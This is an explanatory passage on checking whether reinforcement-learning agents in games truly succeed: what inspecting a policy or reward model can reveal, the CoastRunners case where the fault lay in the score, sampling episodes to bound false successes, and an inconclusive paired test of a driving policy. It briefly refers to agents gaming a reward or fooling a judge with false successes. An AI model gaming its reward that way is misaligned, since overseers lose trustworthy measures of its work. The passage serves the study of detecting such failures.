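Inspecting a policy or reward model is most useful for finding a wrong visual cue, because it can suggest which feature to change in the next test. It can't resolve perceptual ambiguity, because two situations with the same recent frames produce the same activity throughout the network. It also wouldn't have exposed the fault in CoastRunners, which was in the score.

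### Where ground truth runs out

Research platforms such as ViZDoom and the research version of Minecraft let designers read the game's state, so an engine check can score thousands of episodes with little effort. Many commercial games don't allow this. Designers then can't plot the engine check's scores beside the proxy's, and they may have no way to move the camera freely or move a lamp. They also have no reliable measure to use for setting the strength of a penalty or as the hidden judge.

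People can check a sample of episodes instead. If 50 randomly chosen high-scoring episodes are all real successes, up to 6% of high-scoring episodes could still be false successes, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 episodes, all of them real successes. Reviewers who see only the agent's view can also miss the same hidden gap as the judge. Each new policy needs a new sample because it may fail in new ways.

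Huang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested two versions of a driving policy on a real van. The version given extra reinforcement learning got further into a curve in all six paired drives, although neither version completed the route. After six pairs, their test was still inconclusive about whether to keep the version with extra training.
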